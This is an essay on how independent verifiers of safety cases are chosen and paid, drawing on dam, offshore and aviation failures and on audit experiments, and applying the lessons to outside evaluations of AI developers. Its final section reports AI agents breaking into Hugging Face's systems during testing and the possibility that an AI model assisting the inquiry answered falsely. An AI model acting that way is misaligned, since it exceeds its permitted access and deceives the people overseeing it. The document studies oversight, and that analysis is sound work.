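| Where the report goes | Operator | NOPSEMA, as a condition of acceptance | Owner, which files it with FERC |
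| If the operator disagrees | Operator takes the action it considers appropriate and records it | NOPSEMA can refuse the safety case | Owner must justify an alternative, which FERC can change |

In all three, the operator chooses the verifier and in practice pays it, so the differences in control are in the other rows. The American rules would probably have helped Ash Energy's engineer most, because the law lists what she must examine and her report reaches the regulator. The Australian rules would have stopped Ash from narrowing the scope on its own. The British rules would have given her a continuing role and a written record of her objection, but an inspector would have had to look for that record.

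None of the three lets the regulator end the contract or stops the operator from hiring a different verifier next time. American dam owners come closest to being constrained, because FERC would see the new name and could ask about the change.

### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, which needed a declaration that the dam was stable to keep the mine working. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had issued one in June 2018 and another that September.

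The dispute about those declarations centres on the dam's factor of safety, which is the strength of its material divided by the stress that could make it slide. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. The main danger at Brumadinho was liquefaction, in which wet mine waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum factor of 1.3 for this danger, but TÜV SÜD's engineers signed the declarations after calculating a factor of 1.09.

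In May 2018 one of the engineers, Makoto Namba, warned colleagues by email that the dam seemed likely to fall short of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration if it did, and that not signing would immediately stop work at the mine. He expected Vale to pressure them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign.

Brazilian prosecutors say that the consultancy Potamos calculated a safety factor of about 1.06 and would not treat it as adequate, and that Vale then relied on TÜV SÜD for the declaration. They accuse Vale of rewarding consultants who cooperated and punishing those who did not. TÜV SÜD also had other consulting contracts with Vale, so refusing to issue the declaration could have cost it much more than the fee.

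In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale, including its former chief executive, and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide. They also charged both companies with environmental crimes. After a long dispute over jurisdiction, the case moved to the federal courts, and a federal judge accepted the charges in January 2023. This allowed the case to proceed, but the accusations still have to be proved. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse, and relatives of victims and the municipality of Brumadinho have sued it in Munich.

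Vale has settled two other cases. In February 2021 it agreed to provide 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, in reparations to the state of Minas Gerais. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly by relying on stability declarations it had obtained improperly. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

The fact that Vale chose and paid its verifier explains this failure better than ignorance does. The engineers had done the calculation, knew the recommended minimum and understood what a refusal would mean. A verifier that Vale could not replace would have found it much easier to refuse.

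Who paid the verifier does not fully explain the failure. Liquefaction is difficult to predict, and an expert panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers found that the dam's instruments had shown no clear sign of movement before the collapse. Vale's own staff also had access to the 1.09 safety factor and could have acted on it. Without a firm minimum, a verifier paid by the state might have accepted the same low figure. The recommended minimum of 1.3 should therefore have been binding, or the verifier should at least have had to justify any departure from it to the regulator.

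### Nimrod

The Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Fuel leaked after mid-air refuelling, probably reached a very hot pipe and caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

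The ministry project team that managed the Nimrod hired BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, to write most of the safety case. The team also hired QinetiQ, a company formed from the government's defence research agency, as independent adviser. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished.

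QinetiQ should have noticed, but Haddon-Cave found that it had never clarified its role and had sent someone poorly briefed to the meeting at which the ministry was to accept the work. It later supported BAE Systems' work without having read the reports. He also blamed the ministry's project team, which had given the job to someone too junior and supervised them too little. He thought nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

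This counts against the view that stopping the author of a safety case from paying the verifier is enough to fix a weak verifier. The ministry, not BAE Systems, chose QinetiQ and paid it with public money, and the ministry had no profit to protect.

The ministry, however, both operated the aircraft and accepted the safety case. The team that hired QinetiQ wanted to finish the project, so QinetiQ would have displeased its client by raising difficulties, much as TÜV SÜD would have displeased Vale. Payment may explain some of QinetiQ's deference. But QinetiQ also left its role vague and didn't read the reports, and those failures of scope and competence could have happened whoever had paid.

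FERC's preliminary report addresses this problem. If QinetiQ had needed to show, 30 days before the acceptance meeting, that it had read BAE Systems' reports and understood the main hazards, it would have had to count the hazards that were still open. The ministry could then have postponed the meeting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

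American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to people outside government. For the 737 MAX, the FAA authorised a unit within Boeing, whose engineers decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met the rules. Boeing selected and paid these engineers. They did not work for an outside body, so they were not verifiers in the sense used here, but the FAA used them for familiar reasons: it had too few specialists, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best.

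The US House transportation committee's final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The report also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found that some authorised employees knew about the test but that none of them told the FAA.

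An engineer whose salary, promotion and next assignment depend on Boeing has more to lose than a consultant with several clients. Payment therefore explains the silence well, but not much of the rest of the failure. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and important people at the FAA did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault within seconds, an assumption that the FAA's own guidance encouraged. In other disputes the committee examined, FAA managers, whom Boeing did not pay, had sided with Boeing against their own technical staff.

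Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own advisers to them. The act protects direct communication between the unit's members and the FAA, and makes it a civil violation for the manufacturer's managers to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must review certain critical design features itself before delegating them.

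Boeing still pays the engineers. An expert panel that the act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first. The reforms did little to change the manufacturer's everyday influence over the engineers' careers, but they gave the FAA control over who does the work and a way to hear from them, which are two of the three powers Ash Energy had besides payment.

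### Warning signs of a failing verifier

Some of these failures were visible in documents that already existed. A regulator can find such signs without repeating the technical work, but somebody has to be responsible for looking for them.

The clearest sign that an operator is shopping for a favourable verifier is a change of firm soon after an unwelcome finding. A change alone proves little, because operators also switch for innocent reasons such as price. The regulator can ask the departing firm whether any disagreement remained and compare its last draft with the new firm's first report. At Brumadinho, that comparison would have shown two calculations with nearly the same result but different conclusions, which should have prompted the regulator to ask why. HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012) already advises operators to review the verifier's activities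 whenever the verifier changes.

A regulator should also check whether the minimum factor of safety has changed. A non-specialist would not know how to interpret a result of 1.09 on its own, but could see that it is below a minimum of 1.3. If each report had to state the agreed minimum next to the result, and who had agreed to any change, an official with no training in soil mechanics could pick out the cases that needed a specialist.

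Approval of unfinished work is just as easy to spot. On Nimrod, a count of open and unclassified hazards would have contradicted the claim that the job was done. Outstanding repairs can be counted the same way. HSE recommends that operators set a completion date for each action the verifier requests and have a way to escalate unresolved findings to senior managers. If the dates keep slipping and no findings reach senior managers, the verifier has probably stopped pressing the operator to act.

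A lack of reported problems is harder to interpret, because a verifier that has found nothing for five years may be examining an excellent platform or may not be examining it properly. Comparing operators can help, and Potter and Holroyd note that the British industry already reports verifiers' findings voluntarily. If one firm finds 30 faults a year on most platforms but two on its largest client's, the regulator should visit one of that client's platforms itself. Setting a target for the number of faults would be unwise, because verifiers could meet it by reporting minor ones, such as loose handrails.

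The time a verifier spends can show that a check never really took place. An adviser that bills two days for a 2,000-page safety case has not read most of it. Invoices normally go only to the operator, so the regulator would have to ask for them. The regulator can learn much the same by asking the person who signed the report to explain the three most serious hazards and what would happen if the main protection against each one failed, which someone in QinetiQ's position would have struggled to do.

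HSE's older guidance treats several basic defects as grounds for enforcement: an inadequate written scheme, critical equipment left off the list, a verifier who lacks competence or independence, and missing records. These defects are worth checking for, but Vale could have passed most of the checks because it had a qualified firm from a famous group, a written report and a signed declaration.

Pressure on individual checkers leaves fewer documents, and they may be afraid to complain. More than a third of the Boeing employees who answered the 2016 survey, two years before the first crash, said they had felt such pressure, but the survey was Boeing's own. A regulator can run its own confidential survey, asking everyone who signs reports in its sector whether an operator has ever threatened to take its business elsewhere.

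## Keeping the verifier independent of whoever pays

Warning signs usually appear after the verifier has approved something it should have questioned. To prevent these approvals, a regulator has to change what the verifier gains or loses by being strict. Researchers have measured how such changes affect pollution auditors, municipal accountants, bond raters and factory inspectors, but not yet how they affect people who check safety cases.

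### Why leniency pays

Suppose a verification firm expects £200,000 of future profit from an operator that keeps hiring it. The firm has a 90% chance of keeping the client if it approves a doubtful calculation, but only a 50% chance if it objects. Objecting therefore costs it £80,000 on average. If the firm approved the calculation and this was discovered to be lax, it would lose £1 million of other business. But if the chance of that is only 2%, the expected loss is £20,000, and the firm is £60,000 better off approving.

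A firm can come to favor operators even if nobody there makes this calculation or lies. An engineer often has to decide whether a test on one valve is good enough evidence for a similar one, and an honest person could decide either way. If her manager asks her to justify every objection but never an approval, she will start giving operators the benefit of the doubt.

The market can also become more lenient even if every verifier is honest and none lowers its standards. Some firms are stricter than others, and if operators switch to the more lenient ones, as prosecutors say Vale did before the Brumadinho collapse, the strict firms lose work and eventually leave the market.

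This bias is hard to measure because a researcher has to know what the verifier should have found. Pollution audits make that possible, since a second team can go back and repeat the measurement.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

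The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some readings.

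Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed a private audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
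|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random |
| Fee | Negotiated, averaging about 24,000 rupees | Set in advance at 45,000 rupees |
| Who paid | Plant | Central pool |
| Re-measurement | None until the last season, and then without warning | A second team repeated 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The second team came from engineering colleges and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers used these readings to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

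The researchers funded the central pool with money they had raised for the study. The experiment therefore tested only a fund that operators have no influence over, not one that they pay into.

### What the auditors and plants did

Under the usual system, auditors' reports had little connection to plants' actual pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the second team found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, and the second team found 19% there.

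At plants under the usual system, auditors reported that roughly 85% of readings across all pollutants were within the limits, while the second team found about 56%. Under the new system, the gap shrank by 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the second team found 14%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that auditors grow too close to their clients to be impartial under any incentives.

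About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the usual one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, Duflo and her colleagues' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell by nearly half.

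Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the board enforced them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate verification of a safety case would be similarly wasted if the regulator did not act on the findings.

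Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part did the work?

The researchers tested the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately, but higher pay alone probably would not have been enough. Taking all the readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping them, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor with no fear of being caught would still have earned more by continuing to make up numbers.

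The bonuses seem to have helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began at the start of the second year. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who learned that a second team had visited one of their ordinary plants became more accurate at such plants afterwards.

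A bigger difficulty for safety cases is that the second team in Gujarat had something to measure, and a second verifier may not. If two verifiers disagree about whether a platform's shutdown valve and ventilation fans can safely share a power supply, neither can take a reading that settles the matter. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to draw from, whereas the British North Sea has only a few main verifiers.

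### Random choice without re-measurement

Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. The board's software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that four years later the board still only scrutinised the reports and had not introduced on-site rechecks. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the new system but did not adopt it.

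India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Random assignment costs little once the software exists, while rechecks need a second team in the field every season, so governments understandably copy random assignment first. Without rechecks, an auditor who no longer needs to please the plant's owner may still skip the measurements, because nobody will know.

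An Italian reform gives some idea of what choosing auditors at random achieves by itself. Mayors had been able to choose their municipality's auditors, but from 2012 municipalities began to have them drawn by lot from a pool of experts. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The effect was largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture, and it grew with the auditor's expertise.

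Barone, Conti and colleagues studied the same reform in *Auditors conflict of interest* and found nearly the opposite. Reported finances got worse, mostly in places with low social capital, meaning weaker trust and civic life. The researchers also found fewer statistical signs of invented figures there, so they concluded that the accounts had become more truthful.

Both papers count the reform as a success, one because the finances looked better and the other because they looked worse. Without an independent measurement of the accounts, a supporter of the reform can read almost any change as an improvement. A regulator that starts assigning verifiers at random could have the same trouble interpreting a change in the number of reported faults.

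### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a higher rating lets the borrower pay less interest. American agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's switched to charging the issuers (the companies that borrow the money), and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

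*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in bond quality cannot explain the change.

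The increase averaged only about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for those from weaker borrowers, who had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) challenges the conclusion that higher ratings were worse. It found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors, and it attributes this to companies sharing more private information with agencies they have contracts with. The pattern in S&P's increases does not settle the dispute, because weaker borrowers had more reason to want a flattering rating but were also the companies whose private information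 would have been most useful to the agency.

An operator that hires its own verifier for a safety case may show it documents that the operator would never volunteer to an outsider. If a third body hires the verifier instead, the law should give the verifier a right to see the operator's drawings and test records and to speak to its staff. Otherwise, the verifier could be more independent but know less about the operator.

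Changing who pays the verifier can replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that people rating a company for a paying investor lean towards ratings that suit that investor's position. This bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated. A government department that wants a platform to open before an election would be a poor choice to pay the verifier for the same reason.

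### Who pays the factory inspectors

Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass inspections of working conditions. Sometimes the brand pays the inspectors and sometimes the supplier does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of these inspections to examine what affects the number of violations inspectors report.

The records covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men.

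Payment was not assigned at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed from the rest in ways the records do not show. The researchers also had no second inspection of each factory, so they could count what auditors reported but not what they missed. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the bond ratings, and the results on training are a reminder that an independent verifier can still do poor work.

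### A procedure for safety cases

A regulator could combine these lessons in seven steps:

1. It approves a panel of verifiers and draws one at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest.
2. It fixes the fee before the draw.
3. The operator pays a third body, which pays the verifier.
4. A second team repeats part of the work on a random sample of safety cases.
5. The people who do the verification change every few years.
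6. No verifier earns more than a set share of its income from one operator.
7. The verifier sends any disagreement straight to the regulator, which publishes a summary.

**The draw and the fee.** The first step has the best support, but the evidence from Gujarat and Italy supports the draw rather than the approved panel. Gujarat already had an approved list when its auditors were inventing readings. The panel matters for competence, which affected results in both the Italian and the factory studies. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which compares possible auditors of AI systems, warns that public appointment of auditors adds bureaucracy and may cause delay. An operator could also get around the draw by claiming a conflict of interest whenever it drew a strict firm, so the regulator should demand reasons for each objection and track how many each operator makes.

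Fixing the fee stops verifiers from competing by doing less. It is expensive, since the fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the market price. In safety cases, it also rewards verifiers for finishing early. Ash Energy's engineer would have had to work her two extra weeks unpaid. A better arrangement is to fix the hourly rate and a starting budget, and let the third body release more money when the verifier explains what it has found.

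The evidence for separating payment comes mainly from bonds and factories, and the 2014 bond study makes it less certain. The third body needs staff and a bank account, and slow invoice approval could delay the work. An operator can still evade the arrangement by rewarding the verifier with a lucrative consulting contract for other work, since that money never passes through the fund. The rules should therefore ban the verifier from doing other work for the operator during the verification and for a couple of years afterwards.

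**Repeating the work.** If verifying a safety case costs £300,000, and a second team repeats a third of the work on one case in five, the average cost rises by £20,000 a case, or about 7%. These checks could be enough to deter the firm that gained £60,000 by approving a doubtful case. If the second team caught a lax approval half the time, the chance of discovery would be at least 10%. The expected loss from approving the case would then be at least £100,000, more than the £80,000 the firm risks by objecting.

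The second team should work without seeing the first team's conclusions and then compare findings. Where they disagree, a panel has to decide whether the first verifier made a reasonable judgement or missed something obvious, and only an obvious miss should count against it. The regulator could also plant errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposes that whoever hires a monitor should sometimes change the facts at random and see whether the monitor reports it. The regulator and the operator might put a wrong failure rate into a copy of the safety case and see whether the verifier objects. The regulator would then know what the verifier should have found, but this only works for errors simple enough to plant, and the operator could tip the verifier off. Collusion could also undermine rechecks if the two teams know each other and agree to be lenient.

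The factory study supports rotating verification teams, since returning teams reported less. But Gujarat's three-year limit on auditor assignments did not prevent false reports, probably because the next auditor wanted to please its clients just as much. Rotation is also expensive when a verifier needs months to learn a platform. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. A compromise is to replace half the team every three years, so that someone always knows the history. In a small sector, verification firms may swap clients and expect to swap back, which gives each a reason not to embarrass the other.

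**Limits on dependence.** S&P's ratings rose most where fees were likely to be high, which suggests that large clients deserve particular suspicion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, reports that rules in other fields typically set the threshold for fees from one client at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Under a 15% limit, a verifier needs at least seven clients, which may be impossible in a sector with a few large operators unless the verifier also works in other industries. Operators can avoid the limit by spreading contracts among subsidiaries, so the regulator has to count fees across the corporate group.

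Even a strictly enforced limit can leave a verifier with a reason to be lenient. A Gujarat team with a full load of 15 similar plants would have met the limit, since each plant would have supplied only about 7% of its income. But the plants' owners all wanted leniency, so a reputation for it would have helped the team get work from all of them.

**Publishing dissent.** This step has the least direct evidence. The finding that sophisticated investors restrained biased ratings suggests that competent readers help, and American dam inspectors already have to record disagreements among themselves. Publication can expose trade secrets or show a saboteur where a plant is weak, so the public version should be a summary. Having to publish may also make engineers reluctant to put tentative doubts in writing. The easiest way for an operator to evade this step is to talk the verifier out of an objection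 before anyone records it. To prevent that, the verifier could give the regulator its first list of concerns before showing it to the operator, and later explain why it dropped any of them.

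## Who pays for checks on frontier AI developers now

A regulator can impose a procedure like that only on companies that need its permission, and frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly don't. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state makes them wait for an official to accept a safety case before releasing a model. Most outside checks happen because a developer agreed to them, on terms it negotiated with the checkers.

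OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But most outside testers of frontier models have worked through an external interface, much as a customer would, so they can't see how the company trains the model, monitors it or uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the policy research group GovAI in September 2026, therefore recommended embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such programmes within two months.

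### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for three people to read in that time, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models.

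The reading used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That figure excludes the researchers' pay, which may have been the smaller cost. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 per person per day, three people on site for six days would cost $36,000, less than a tenth of the credits, though work away from the site would add to this. By contrast, most of the cost of inspecting a dam or a platform is people's time.

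A customer would presumably have paid $400,000 for the credits, so they probably cost OpenAI less than that to supply. METR would have found them hard to replace, because buying time on another developer's model would have meant sending OpenAI's internal records to a competitor.

Using OpenAI's model also weakened the findings. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its answers to them were deliberately false. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, called the work a "slop-vestigation" and said that the AI's analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Public money for the credits would not have solved this, because the team needed either a model it had better reason to trust or many more people.

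### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because its evaluators may also work for other developers.

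METR says it takes no funding from the large AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Its donors therefore pay the team's salaries, while Anthropic provides the office and equipment. METR can publish its conclusions on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

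These terms are better than the evaluators had expected. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

Anthropic gives its newer partners less access than METR. The company is developing three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

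The consultancy Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, are also at an early stage. They will attack Claude's safeguards to find weaknesses and test whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this first phase, according to the French technology site Clubic, which gives no price. The contract may still meet Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially, because a consultancy of Accenture's size probably doesn't depend on any one client. But Clubic adds that each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, which makes Accenture a business partner as well as an evaluator.

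Anthropic says that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. It also compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

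In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the funding. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, accepts no payment for its six weeks of work. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks.

OpenAI has kept most of the other powers. It approves each member of Transluce's team, though it says it screens for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report but must let OpenAI request redactions, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

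That committee also hears disputes that Transluce cannot settle with OpenAI's managers. These disputes stay within the organisation that caused them, as fee disputes do at Britain's offshore and nuclear regulators. Transluce can apply pressure that most verifiers cannot, because it will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that a model tries to subvert the controls on itself or its successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results it achieves, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle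 on a broader check of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call verification. It will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to fix problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his AI newsletter, thezvi, that this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

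| Check | Who pays | Who sees the findings | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI | OpenAI gave the computing credits | Public | Six days on site |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives office and equipment | Public, after redactions | As long as Anthropic allows |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Anthropic; public only if it approves | Review of one chapter, perhaps more later |
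| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; limited publication | First phase, length not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Board committee in full; public after redactions | Six weeks; follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI covers computing; any fee not reported | Public, in two reports, after redactions | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | METR says it takes no developer funding | Not reported | Not reported |
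| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | Not reported |

The developer chose the checker in every row of the table. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI involves no fee, but it gives OpenAI much the same control over Transluce as Ash Energy had over its verifier. OpenAI can decline to extend the pilot and can refuse access while it is running.

### What counts as employee-like access

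In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

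For example, suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Under Apollo's terms, if the engineer is not on the list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

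These rules can be defended, since an engineer may be mistaken or may reveal a secret unrelated to safety. But an employee with bad news must expect managers to hear about the conversation, and will probably think hard before starting it. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Recent dismissals may make employees more reluctant. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the investigators' technical contact, wrote that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. Korbak and his colleagues have an obvious grievance, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside, and the published terms support their point about access.

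OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. The four agreements are pilots. Transluce says it plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but that the details are not final, so OpenAI could still narrow it.

### Donors, job offers and AEF-1

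Many evaluators that refuse developers' money rely on donors instead. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this does not make them independent. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which in turn fund many of the organisations that evaluate those companies, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

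David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complains more narrowly that METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR answers that it takes no money from the large developers. It also has a written conflict-of-interest test, which requires staff to describe a possible conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

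Donors who own shares in Anthropic could gain from a favorable report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI. But many of these donors give money because they think AI is dangerous, which would push an evaluator towards more alarming findings. Bak-Coleman documents the connections in detail but does not show that they changed a finding. His objection doesn't require this, because it is mainly about whether the public can reasonably trust such a system.

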